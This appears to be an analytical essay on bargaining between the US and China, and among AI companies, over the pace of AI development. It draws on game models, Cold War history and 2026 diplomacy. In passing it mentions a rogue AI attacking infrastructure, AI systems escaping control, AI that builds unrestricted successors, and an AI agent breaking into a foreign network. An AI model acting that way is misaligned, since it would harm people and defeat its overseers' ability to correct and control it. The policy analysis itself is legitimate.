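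The players favored very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, so they prioritized identifying the attacker quickly. They also wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure and a response plan written before any crisis.

All the players were American officials, so the exercise had no trailing team and can't show whether a laggard would hold firm. It does suggest that a leader could wrongly blame a rogue AI's attack on a laggard that had threatened sabotage, and retaliate against it.

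War games with a team on each side give some idea of what a trailing team might do. In the few that Abecassis has seen, the teams often sabotaged each other and development slowed. This fits neither a leader forcing its rival to accept its lead nor a trailing team stopping the race.

Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on a larger sample in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), using 43 runs over four years of Intelligence Rising, a game about rivalry over AI. Facilitators noticed that agreements between players emerged repeatedly, but so did challenges to them, and that cybersecurity was crucial. The game's rules partly determine these patterns. If a game makes stealing a model easy, for example, trailing teams will probably steal more.

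Beliefs seem to drive much of what players do. In the RAND exercises, for example, players who expected a first-mover advantage favored more aggressive responses. But players arrive with their beliefs, so the exercises can't separate the effect of a belief from the effect of being the kind of person who holds it.

Such games can suggest hypotheses, but they can't establish how often a response would occur. A response that players would choose half the time would still appear in all four runs of a scenario one time in sixteen. RAND plans to look for trends only after it has completed enough runs. Even a thousand runs would measure only the behavior of players, most of whom are neither Chinese officials nor responsible for a real war.

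A more useful exercise would keep the scenario fixed and change only what the trailing team was told about the consequences of coming second. Half the teams could be told that the leader would dominate them permanently, and half that they could catch up within a year. If the two groups escalated equally often, the case that commitment tactics favor the trailing side would lose much of its support. If the first group escalated far more, the leader would have reason to pay as much attention to its rival's fears as to its weapons.

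## Promises, the size of the gap and the chances of an agreement

Neither side can get an agreed limit on AI from threats alone. A laggard that agrees to wait, or to give up sabotage, needs assurance that the leader won't use the time to become dominant. The leader needs to know that the laggard isn't racing in secret. The laggard's promise is easier to believe because it has to hold only while the leader is able to punish cheating, whereas the leader's promise has to hold after the leader is too strong for anyone to punish.

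### The trouble with a dominant state's promise

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Restraint here means only a promise not to destroy or subjugate other states with powerful AI, which the United States would keep developing. They aim to protect the United States from a preventive attack, so the promise only has to make waiting look better to China than attacking, even if China remains uneasy.

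One obstacle to an agreement is the power shift problem, an extreme form of the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. A fine that looks enormous now could be trivial to the leader after years of AI-driven growth, and a state that no longer needs allies or trading partners has less reason to care what they think of it.

Another problem is type shift. In game theory, a player's "type" is its hidden preferences. Standard models of signaling assume that types never change, but governments' preferences do. A rival that trusts the current president still has to wonder how the next one would behave, and how the same officials would behave with more power than anyone has ever held.

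In their model, the laggard should attack if it thinks the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is greater than the harm of war divided by the harm of subjugation. With the harms used earlier, 10 for war and 40 for a rival's breakthrough, even a leader that everyone trusts today could be attacked if its rival thought it was more than 25 percent likely to turn aggressive before the breakthrough. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, so a project that takes longer than that may outlast the president who made the promise.

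### What the leader could pay

A costly signal is an action that is supposed to be too burdensome for a state that doesn't mean it. Patell and Guest use political scientist Kai Quek's scheme, which sorts these signals by when the state bears the burden and whether its later conduct changes that burden. Some of the examples below are adapted from theirs.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Effect on an aggressive leader |
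|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Restrains it if the penalty is larger than the gains from dominance |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Expensive research on making AI systems obey rules | None, because it pays and waits |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing that research year after year | None, because it pays and waits |
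| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | Assets left with a third party | Restrains it if the deposit is larger than the gains from dominance |

Suppose the leader would lose 10 in a war, and dominance would be worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would accept up to 10 in unrecoverable spending on reassurance to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate. An aggressive leader would therefore match any sum a restrained one would spend, so the laggard can't tell from the spending which type it faces, only that the leader doesn't want a war yet.

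Tied hands and reducible costs work differently, because even an aggressive leader would keep a promise that would cost it more than 50 to break. The laggard then doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained from it, and other countries couldn't do much to a state that already dominated them. Patell and Guest think that some cost would remain, since ruling as a tyrant is less pleasant than being admired, but that it would probably be too small.

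A deposit, or escrow, doesn't need an angry audience. A third party would hold American assets and return them only if the United States kept its word. But if the third party returns them on a fixed date, an aggressive leader will wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest permanently keeping many AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control, while American companies use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. An aggressive United States might take them back by force, but it would then have to attack its rival and the host at the same time.

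The Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers also suggest that anyone with drones could destroy the deposit. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

### Giving up the ability to dominate

The leader could instead make domination very difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. This makes its promise credible by limiting its own later choices, as an army does in Schelling's example of burning a bridge behind it. The leader might build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to help subjugate another country even when their own government asks.

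Weapons could have similar limits. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, which would fire only in response to an attack. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself if it enters a rival's airspace. They also consider a switch that would cut the power to the leader's military data centers if sensors detected that the leader had struck first.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained an automatic penalty of this kind. If a member reported serious cheating, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and Russia and China refused to recognize the result. An automatic penalty therefore still depends on other states accepting that the trigger was genuine.

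Verification is the main weakness of all these guarantees. A rival would have to check that the AI systems it knows about have the promised limits and that no secret systems exist. Patell and Guest expect the second check to require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. A leader that allowed this tracking would reveal to its rival which sites to attack.

Two other problems would remain even with perfect inspections. An AI system that refuses to design weapons may still make scientific discoveries that lead to them. It may also help build a successor without limits. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to pass its restrictions on to the next, but they warn that this could make mistakes permanent, because developers would lose the ability to correct a system's goals.

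They also describe measures that need no new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and Congress could tighten its control over first strikes and covert action. Each measure is weak alone, but they hope several together might be enough. Beijing would be hard to convince that Congress had real control, because the Trump administration struck Iran's nuclear program in 2025 and maintained that it didn't need approval from Congress.

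Being able to make binding promises also has a drawback. Patell and Guest note that if the United States could reliably commit itself, rivals would have more reason to pressure it into commitments that go well beyond respecting sovereignty.

### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

The analysis so far assumes the laggard is certain that the leader will become dominant. Real governments may have at least three doubts: whether AI can make a state dominant, whether the United States will be that state, and whether it would use the power to subjugate them. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts greatly reduce what a promise needs to achieve.

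If China were sure that the United States would become dominant, American reassurance would have to bring the perceived chance of aggression below the 25 percent limit. If China instead thinks there is a 70 percent chance that such dominance is possible and a 60 percent chance that the United States would reach it, the chance of both is 42 percent. American reassurance then has to bring the perceived chance of aggression only below about 60 percent, and modest measures might do that. If China also expects to catch up within a few years, the promise doesn't have to last forever.

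This is the most useful part of Patell and Guest's argument. It implies that the leader should make its promises early, when it feels the least need to, because the doubts that make it easy to promise will shrink if AI progress continues. Boasts about winning the race shrink those doubts faster, and even reassurance can do so unintentionally. Patell and Guest warn, for example, that new rules for AI-designed weapons might convince a rival that such weapons are close.

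### Sharing technology instead of paying cash

A leader could also offer something of value now in return for the laggard's restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, ask in a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, whether the leader could offer its own technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

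Their model has two states with unequal stocks of AI knowledge. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it something.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. Any new discovery at the frontier may turn out to be "transformative AI". The state that makes it gains in every later round, the other state loses in every later round, and the race is over.
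4. If the race isn't over, the state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

Each state also earns income from the ordinary AI knowledge it holds. It earns more from a discovery that it alone holds than from one that both states hold.

In the bargain Stafford and Trager study, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap never changes. If either side cheats, both resume racing and never return to the deal. The leader gives up some income but is sure to reach transformative AI first, and it no longer has to worry about the laggard's accidents. The laggard keeps gaining knowledge at no cost and doesn't repeat the leader's mistakes.

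Paying the laggard a single large sum to stop racing fails because it can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments can fail because both sides can foresee when they will end. Suppose the laggard would give up the race without being paid once it was five discoveries behind. The leader will stop paying at that point, because it no longer gets anything for its money. When the laggard is four behind, it can see that one more discovery by the leader will end the payments, so it does better to start racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and sees little point in paying when the gap is three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the two sides never make the deal.

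Sharing technology avoids this because the laggard never falls further behind. It can resume the race in the tenth year with the same prospects as in the first, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing. The leader's promise is believable because the laggard remains able to punish a breach, which a dominant state's rivals cannot do.

Cash isn't always worse, since Stafford and Trager find conditions under which only cash works. But cash agreements unravel when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is a long way off, because the laggard can then predict when the payments will stop.

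### Neither too close nor too far behind

The size of the gap determines whether the bargain is possible. The table uses an example that Stafford and Trager plot, in which losing the race is four times as bad as winning it is good. The chances of winning are calculated from the model's rules, on the assumption that both states race to the end.

| Laggard's distance behind | Its chance of winning a race | Would the laggard take the deal? | Would the leader keep sharing? |
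|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | Yes | No |

A laggard that is one step behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. When it is three steps behind, the leader isn't worried enough to offer it anything in return for giving up. An agreement is more likely when the gap is between these two, a pattern Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks effect".

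Surprisingly, high stakes make the bargain possible in this example. If losing the race is only as bad as winning is good, the laggard would take the deal whatever the size of the gap, but the leader would never share, because a small risk of losing doesn't worry it enough. Raising the stakes makes the leader more willing to share, and both sides then agree when the gap is in a middle range.

The result also depends on how profitable ordinary AI is. If it earns little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out voluntarily or accepts a deal, so a large gap prevents conflict. If it earns a lot, the two can't reach an agreement, whatever the size of the gap, because the income alone is enough reason for the laggard to do its own research and the leader doesn't want to give up its exclusive discoveries. AI companies' revenue has grown so quickly that the present contest may be moving toward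 the high-profit case.

The model measures the gap in discoveries, so it can't show whether six or seven months is too large or too small. China already gets much of what this bargain would offer by copying, without promising anything. Better American security would make an offer to share worth more, but without such an offer it could produce the desperate laggard described earlier.

Stafford and Trager also tested whether the bargain survives when one side can cheat in secret. In one version, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research. In the other, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader instead hands over discoveries on a fixed schedule. The bargain survives in both versions under some conditions. In the second version, it can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that goes too long without a discovery may have nothing left to hand over,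 and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

The model leaves out sabotage and war, and it ends when someone reaches transformative AI. Under the bargain, the leader always gets there first, keeping its last discovery to itself. The laggard agrees to come second and accept the consequences. That is reasonable if they are tolerable, but a laggard that expects subjugation would also need the kind of promise Patell and Guest discuss.

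### When both sides would rather pause

A moratorium asks both sides to stop, so neither has to accept defeat in advance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a moratorium would be in each state's own interest. Each state either races or pauses to make its system safe. Racing carries a 15 percent chance that the system the state builds escapes control, which harms both states. Pausing is slower but doesn't rule out winning, so it resembles careful development more than a complete halt.

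The important quantity is how bad a loss of control would be compared with the value of winning safely. The table uses the paper's formulas, with moderate technological uncertainty, to give the lowest level of this quantity at which each state would pause if it expected the other to pause too.

| Leader's chance of winning if both behave alike | What a safe loser gets | Leader pauses above | Laggard pauses above |
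|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no real leader) | Nothing | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 80% | Nothing | 0 | 1.81 |
| 80% | 30% of the winner's value | 0 | 0.97 |

A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning will pause alongside its rival no matter how mild the disaster would be. The laggard will pause only if losing control would be nearly twice as bad as winning is good. Cutting corners helps the laggard more, since it raises the laggard's chance of winning from 20 to 35 percent but the leader's only from 80 to 89. A laggard that races alone also adds about 5 percentage points to the risk of disaster, compared with about 13 for a leader, because the laggard will probably lose.

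If a loss of control would be as bad as winning is good, the leader in the second row pauses and the laggard keeps racing. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion".

This seems to contradict Stafford and Trager, whose laggard becomes more willing to hold back as the gap grows while their leader becomes less willing. The models differ in what each side gains or loses by holding back. In Stafford and Trager's model, racing costs the laggard money and staying out earns it technology, while the leader has to give something away. In the moratorium model, the laggard loses nothing by racing except its share of the risk, and gets nothing for pausing. A clear lead may therefore make the leader more willing to slow down without giving the laggard any reason to follow. One possible remedy is to guarantee the laggard a share of the benefits. In the last row of the table, a guaranteed 30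 percent nearly halves the laggard's threshold, provided it believes the guarantee.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes letters from experts, opinion polls, new government safety institutes, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. China signed the declaration, but the polls are American and most of the institutes are in countries allied with the United States. In their own model, the laggard's opinion matters most. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of the researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

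### The nuclear bargain of 1968

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 that the treaty should ban the spread of weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected that this would divide the world permanently into haves and have-nots. The superpowers gave way, and the final text obliges members to help one another with the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

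Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here. American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of the objecting countries could build nuclear weapons within a decade, so the superpowers had reason to offer them something. Most other countries were far enough from a bomb that help with reactors was worth more to them. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

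The historian Dane Swango disputes this reading. He argues that when the United States joined the treaty, it had not committed to helping countries that gave up the bomb, and that it was willing to help some that did not join. Stafford and Trager answer that the promise of help was essential to persuading the others to sign. They also admit that, in some studies, countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. American military alliances also deserve part of the credit, because countries under American protection had less need for a bomb.

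Both sides made promises in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The laggard's ability to resume its program makes the bargain credible, but it also lets the laggard leave. The nuclear states promised to pursue disarmament but set no deadline. More than half a century later they still have their weapons, and nobody could make them keep that promise.

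The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is an imperfect guide to the AI contest between the United States and China. The two strongest rivals at the time, the United States and the Soviet Union, both wanted other countries to forgo nuclear weapons and could press their allies to agree. In AI, the trailing country is one of the two strongest rivals. Inspectors can also usually tell a power reactor from a bomb plant, but the same general-purpose AI model may help with both medicine and weapons.

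### Missile defense in the 1980s

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program to protect the United States from nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that even an imperfect shield would let the United States strike first and then stop whatever missiles the Soviet Union had left. Like superintelligence today, the shield had not been built, and Soviet leaders feared it before there was any evidence that it would work.

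Reagan tried to reassure the Soviets by offering to share his missile defense technology. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take the offer seriously, because the United States wouldn't even share its milking machines. His doubt was reasonable, because the technology didn't exist yet and a future president might not want to hand it over. Stafford and Trager's bargain is easier to believe because the leader makes small deliveries from the beginning, and the laggard can go back to racing if one doesn't arrive.

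Reagan and Gorbachev came close to an agreement at Reykjavik, where they discussed deep cuts in their arsenals and even the abolition of nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev insisted that the United States keep its missile defense research inside the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal.

People still argue about whether the program helped arms control or hindered it. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister at the time, later called it the most important decision of Reagan's presidency. Its defenders point out that the Soviets walked out of arms talks in late 1983 and came back in 1985, when missile defense was on the agenda. The physicist Pavel Podvig, who studied Soviet documents, concluded in 2017 that the program was not decisive and had seriously complicated the negotiations. Soviet planners had soon found ways to counter a shield without building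 one of their own.

The order of events supports Podvig's view. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a treaty on intermediate-range missiles wait for a settlement on missile defense, and the two countries signed that treaty in December. The Soviets dropped the same condition for long-range weapons in 1989, and a treaty followed in 1991. By then the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov had argued publicly that the shield would never work well and was not worth delaying a deal over. The agreements came after the trailing side had become less afraid. Fear may still have helped bring the Soviets to the table, and Gorbachev also had economic reasons to want a deal.

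Some of Reagan's advisers had hoped to trade away his missile defense program, but Reagan sincerely wanted it and was unwilling to give it up. An American government that really wants superintelligence would have the same difficulty using it as a bargaining chip.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries warn each other of serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept controls on chip exports out of the proposal. Less than a week later the two governments announced a warning channel and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese call it the "AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted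 in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Super intelligence is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

Bessent gave more detail on November 10, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a small amount of the sharing that Stafford and Trager model, which includes knowledge about how to use a technology safely. But the United States asks for no restraint in return, and China offers none.

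Six days later, the United States tightened its chip controls. The new rule requires American suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*, a report in Ukrainian, puts the threshold at roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the rule violated understandings between the two countries.

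That complaint is hard to judge, because the Americans had kept chips out of the September proposal. But the timing illustrates the type shift problem. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* attributes the rule largely to domestic politics. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and the administration, which had previously resisted tougher controls, needed to calm the outcry. American policy on the most important resource in the contest had changed within weeks, for reasons that had little to do with what China had promised or done in the talks.

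Nvidia had long argued that selling chips to China would make it dependent on the United States. GZERO Media replies that China is already dependent and is building its own chip industry anyway. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader helps the laggard in exchange for restraint. Neither selling chips without conditions nor restricting sales fits those terms, because unconditional sales require no restraint from China, and restrictions hold it back while offering nothing in return.

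When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI stays under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

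BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims a broader agreement on AI safety, but the other accounts of the summit don't support it. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Trump telling the Asia-Pacific leaders gathered there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

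Both sides give up very little by making the promise about military decisions. Neither can inspect the other's command systems, and a state could keep the promise completely while using AI to design weapons that its rival couldn't defend against. Patell and Guest would class it as cheap talk, a statement that an insincere government can make as easily as a sincere one. But they think such diplomacy is a useful base for promises that require more of each side, and that regular meetings can show whether a government's intentions are changing.

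The warning channel has more potential because each side can test it. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, Beijing would learn whether Washington warned it before Chinese engineers noticed the break-in. A few prompt warnings would be better evidence of good faith than a summit statement, though they would show only that a government is honest about accidents. On the day of the summit, the two countries had still not settled how the channel would work, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report.

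Relations then got worse. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that Beijing called the chip rule "economic coercion", and that the United States warned American companies about the dangers of doing business in China. Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* adds that the United States had announced new 20 percent tariffs, in line with an earlier agreement, and that the trade truce was due to run only through January. The two presidents still expected to meet again in Miami in December.

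So far neither government has promised to limit how fast it develops AI or how capable its systems become. The trailing power has not offered to stay out of the race or give up sabotage, and the leader has not offered to share its technology or the gains.

### Companies that offer to slow down

The clearest offers to slow down have come from American companies. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta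 implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The promise about evaluators is the easiest to believe, because outsiders can see whether a company has let them in. A promise to slow down is harder to believe because a company can drop it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had made the pledge to itself and could release itself from it, much as Schelling's house buyer could be released from his bet.

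The new rule is more believable than the old one in one respect, because a company promises to stop only when it is well ahead, and stopping then would not ruin it. Tan's model and the moratorium model both suggest that a clear lead makes restraint easier.

It is also much less useful to everyone else. In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so if every company followed this rule, none would pause when the race was most intense. American companies may be six months ahead of their Chinese competitors but only weeks ahead of one another, in which case their lead over China would be large enough for them to slow down, but their lead over one another would not. Outsiders also can't predict when the rule will apply unless they know how large a lead counts as significant.

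Under this rule, a rival that wants the leader to pause would remove the leader's reason to stop by catching up, and would gain nothing by staying behind. An offer to pause if the rival also pauses would give the rival a reason to cooperate, but each side would need to know that the other had stopped. Outside evaluators could help if companies let them tell competitors what they saw. Chinese developers would also have to let the evaluators in, and no one has yet offered those developers anything in return.
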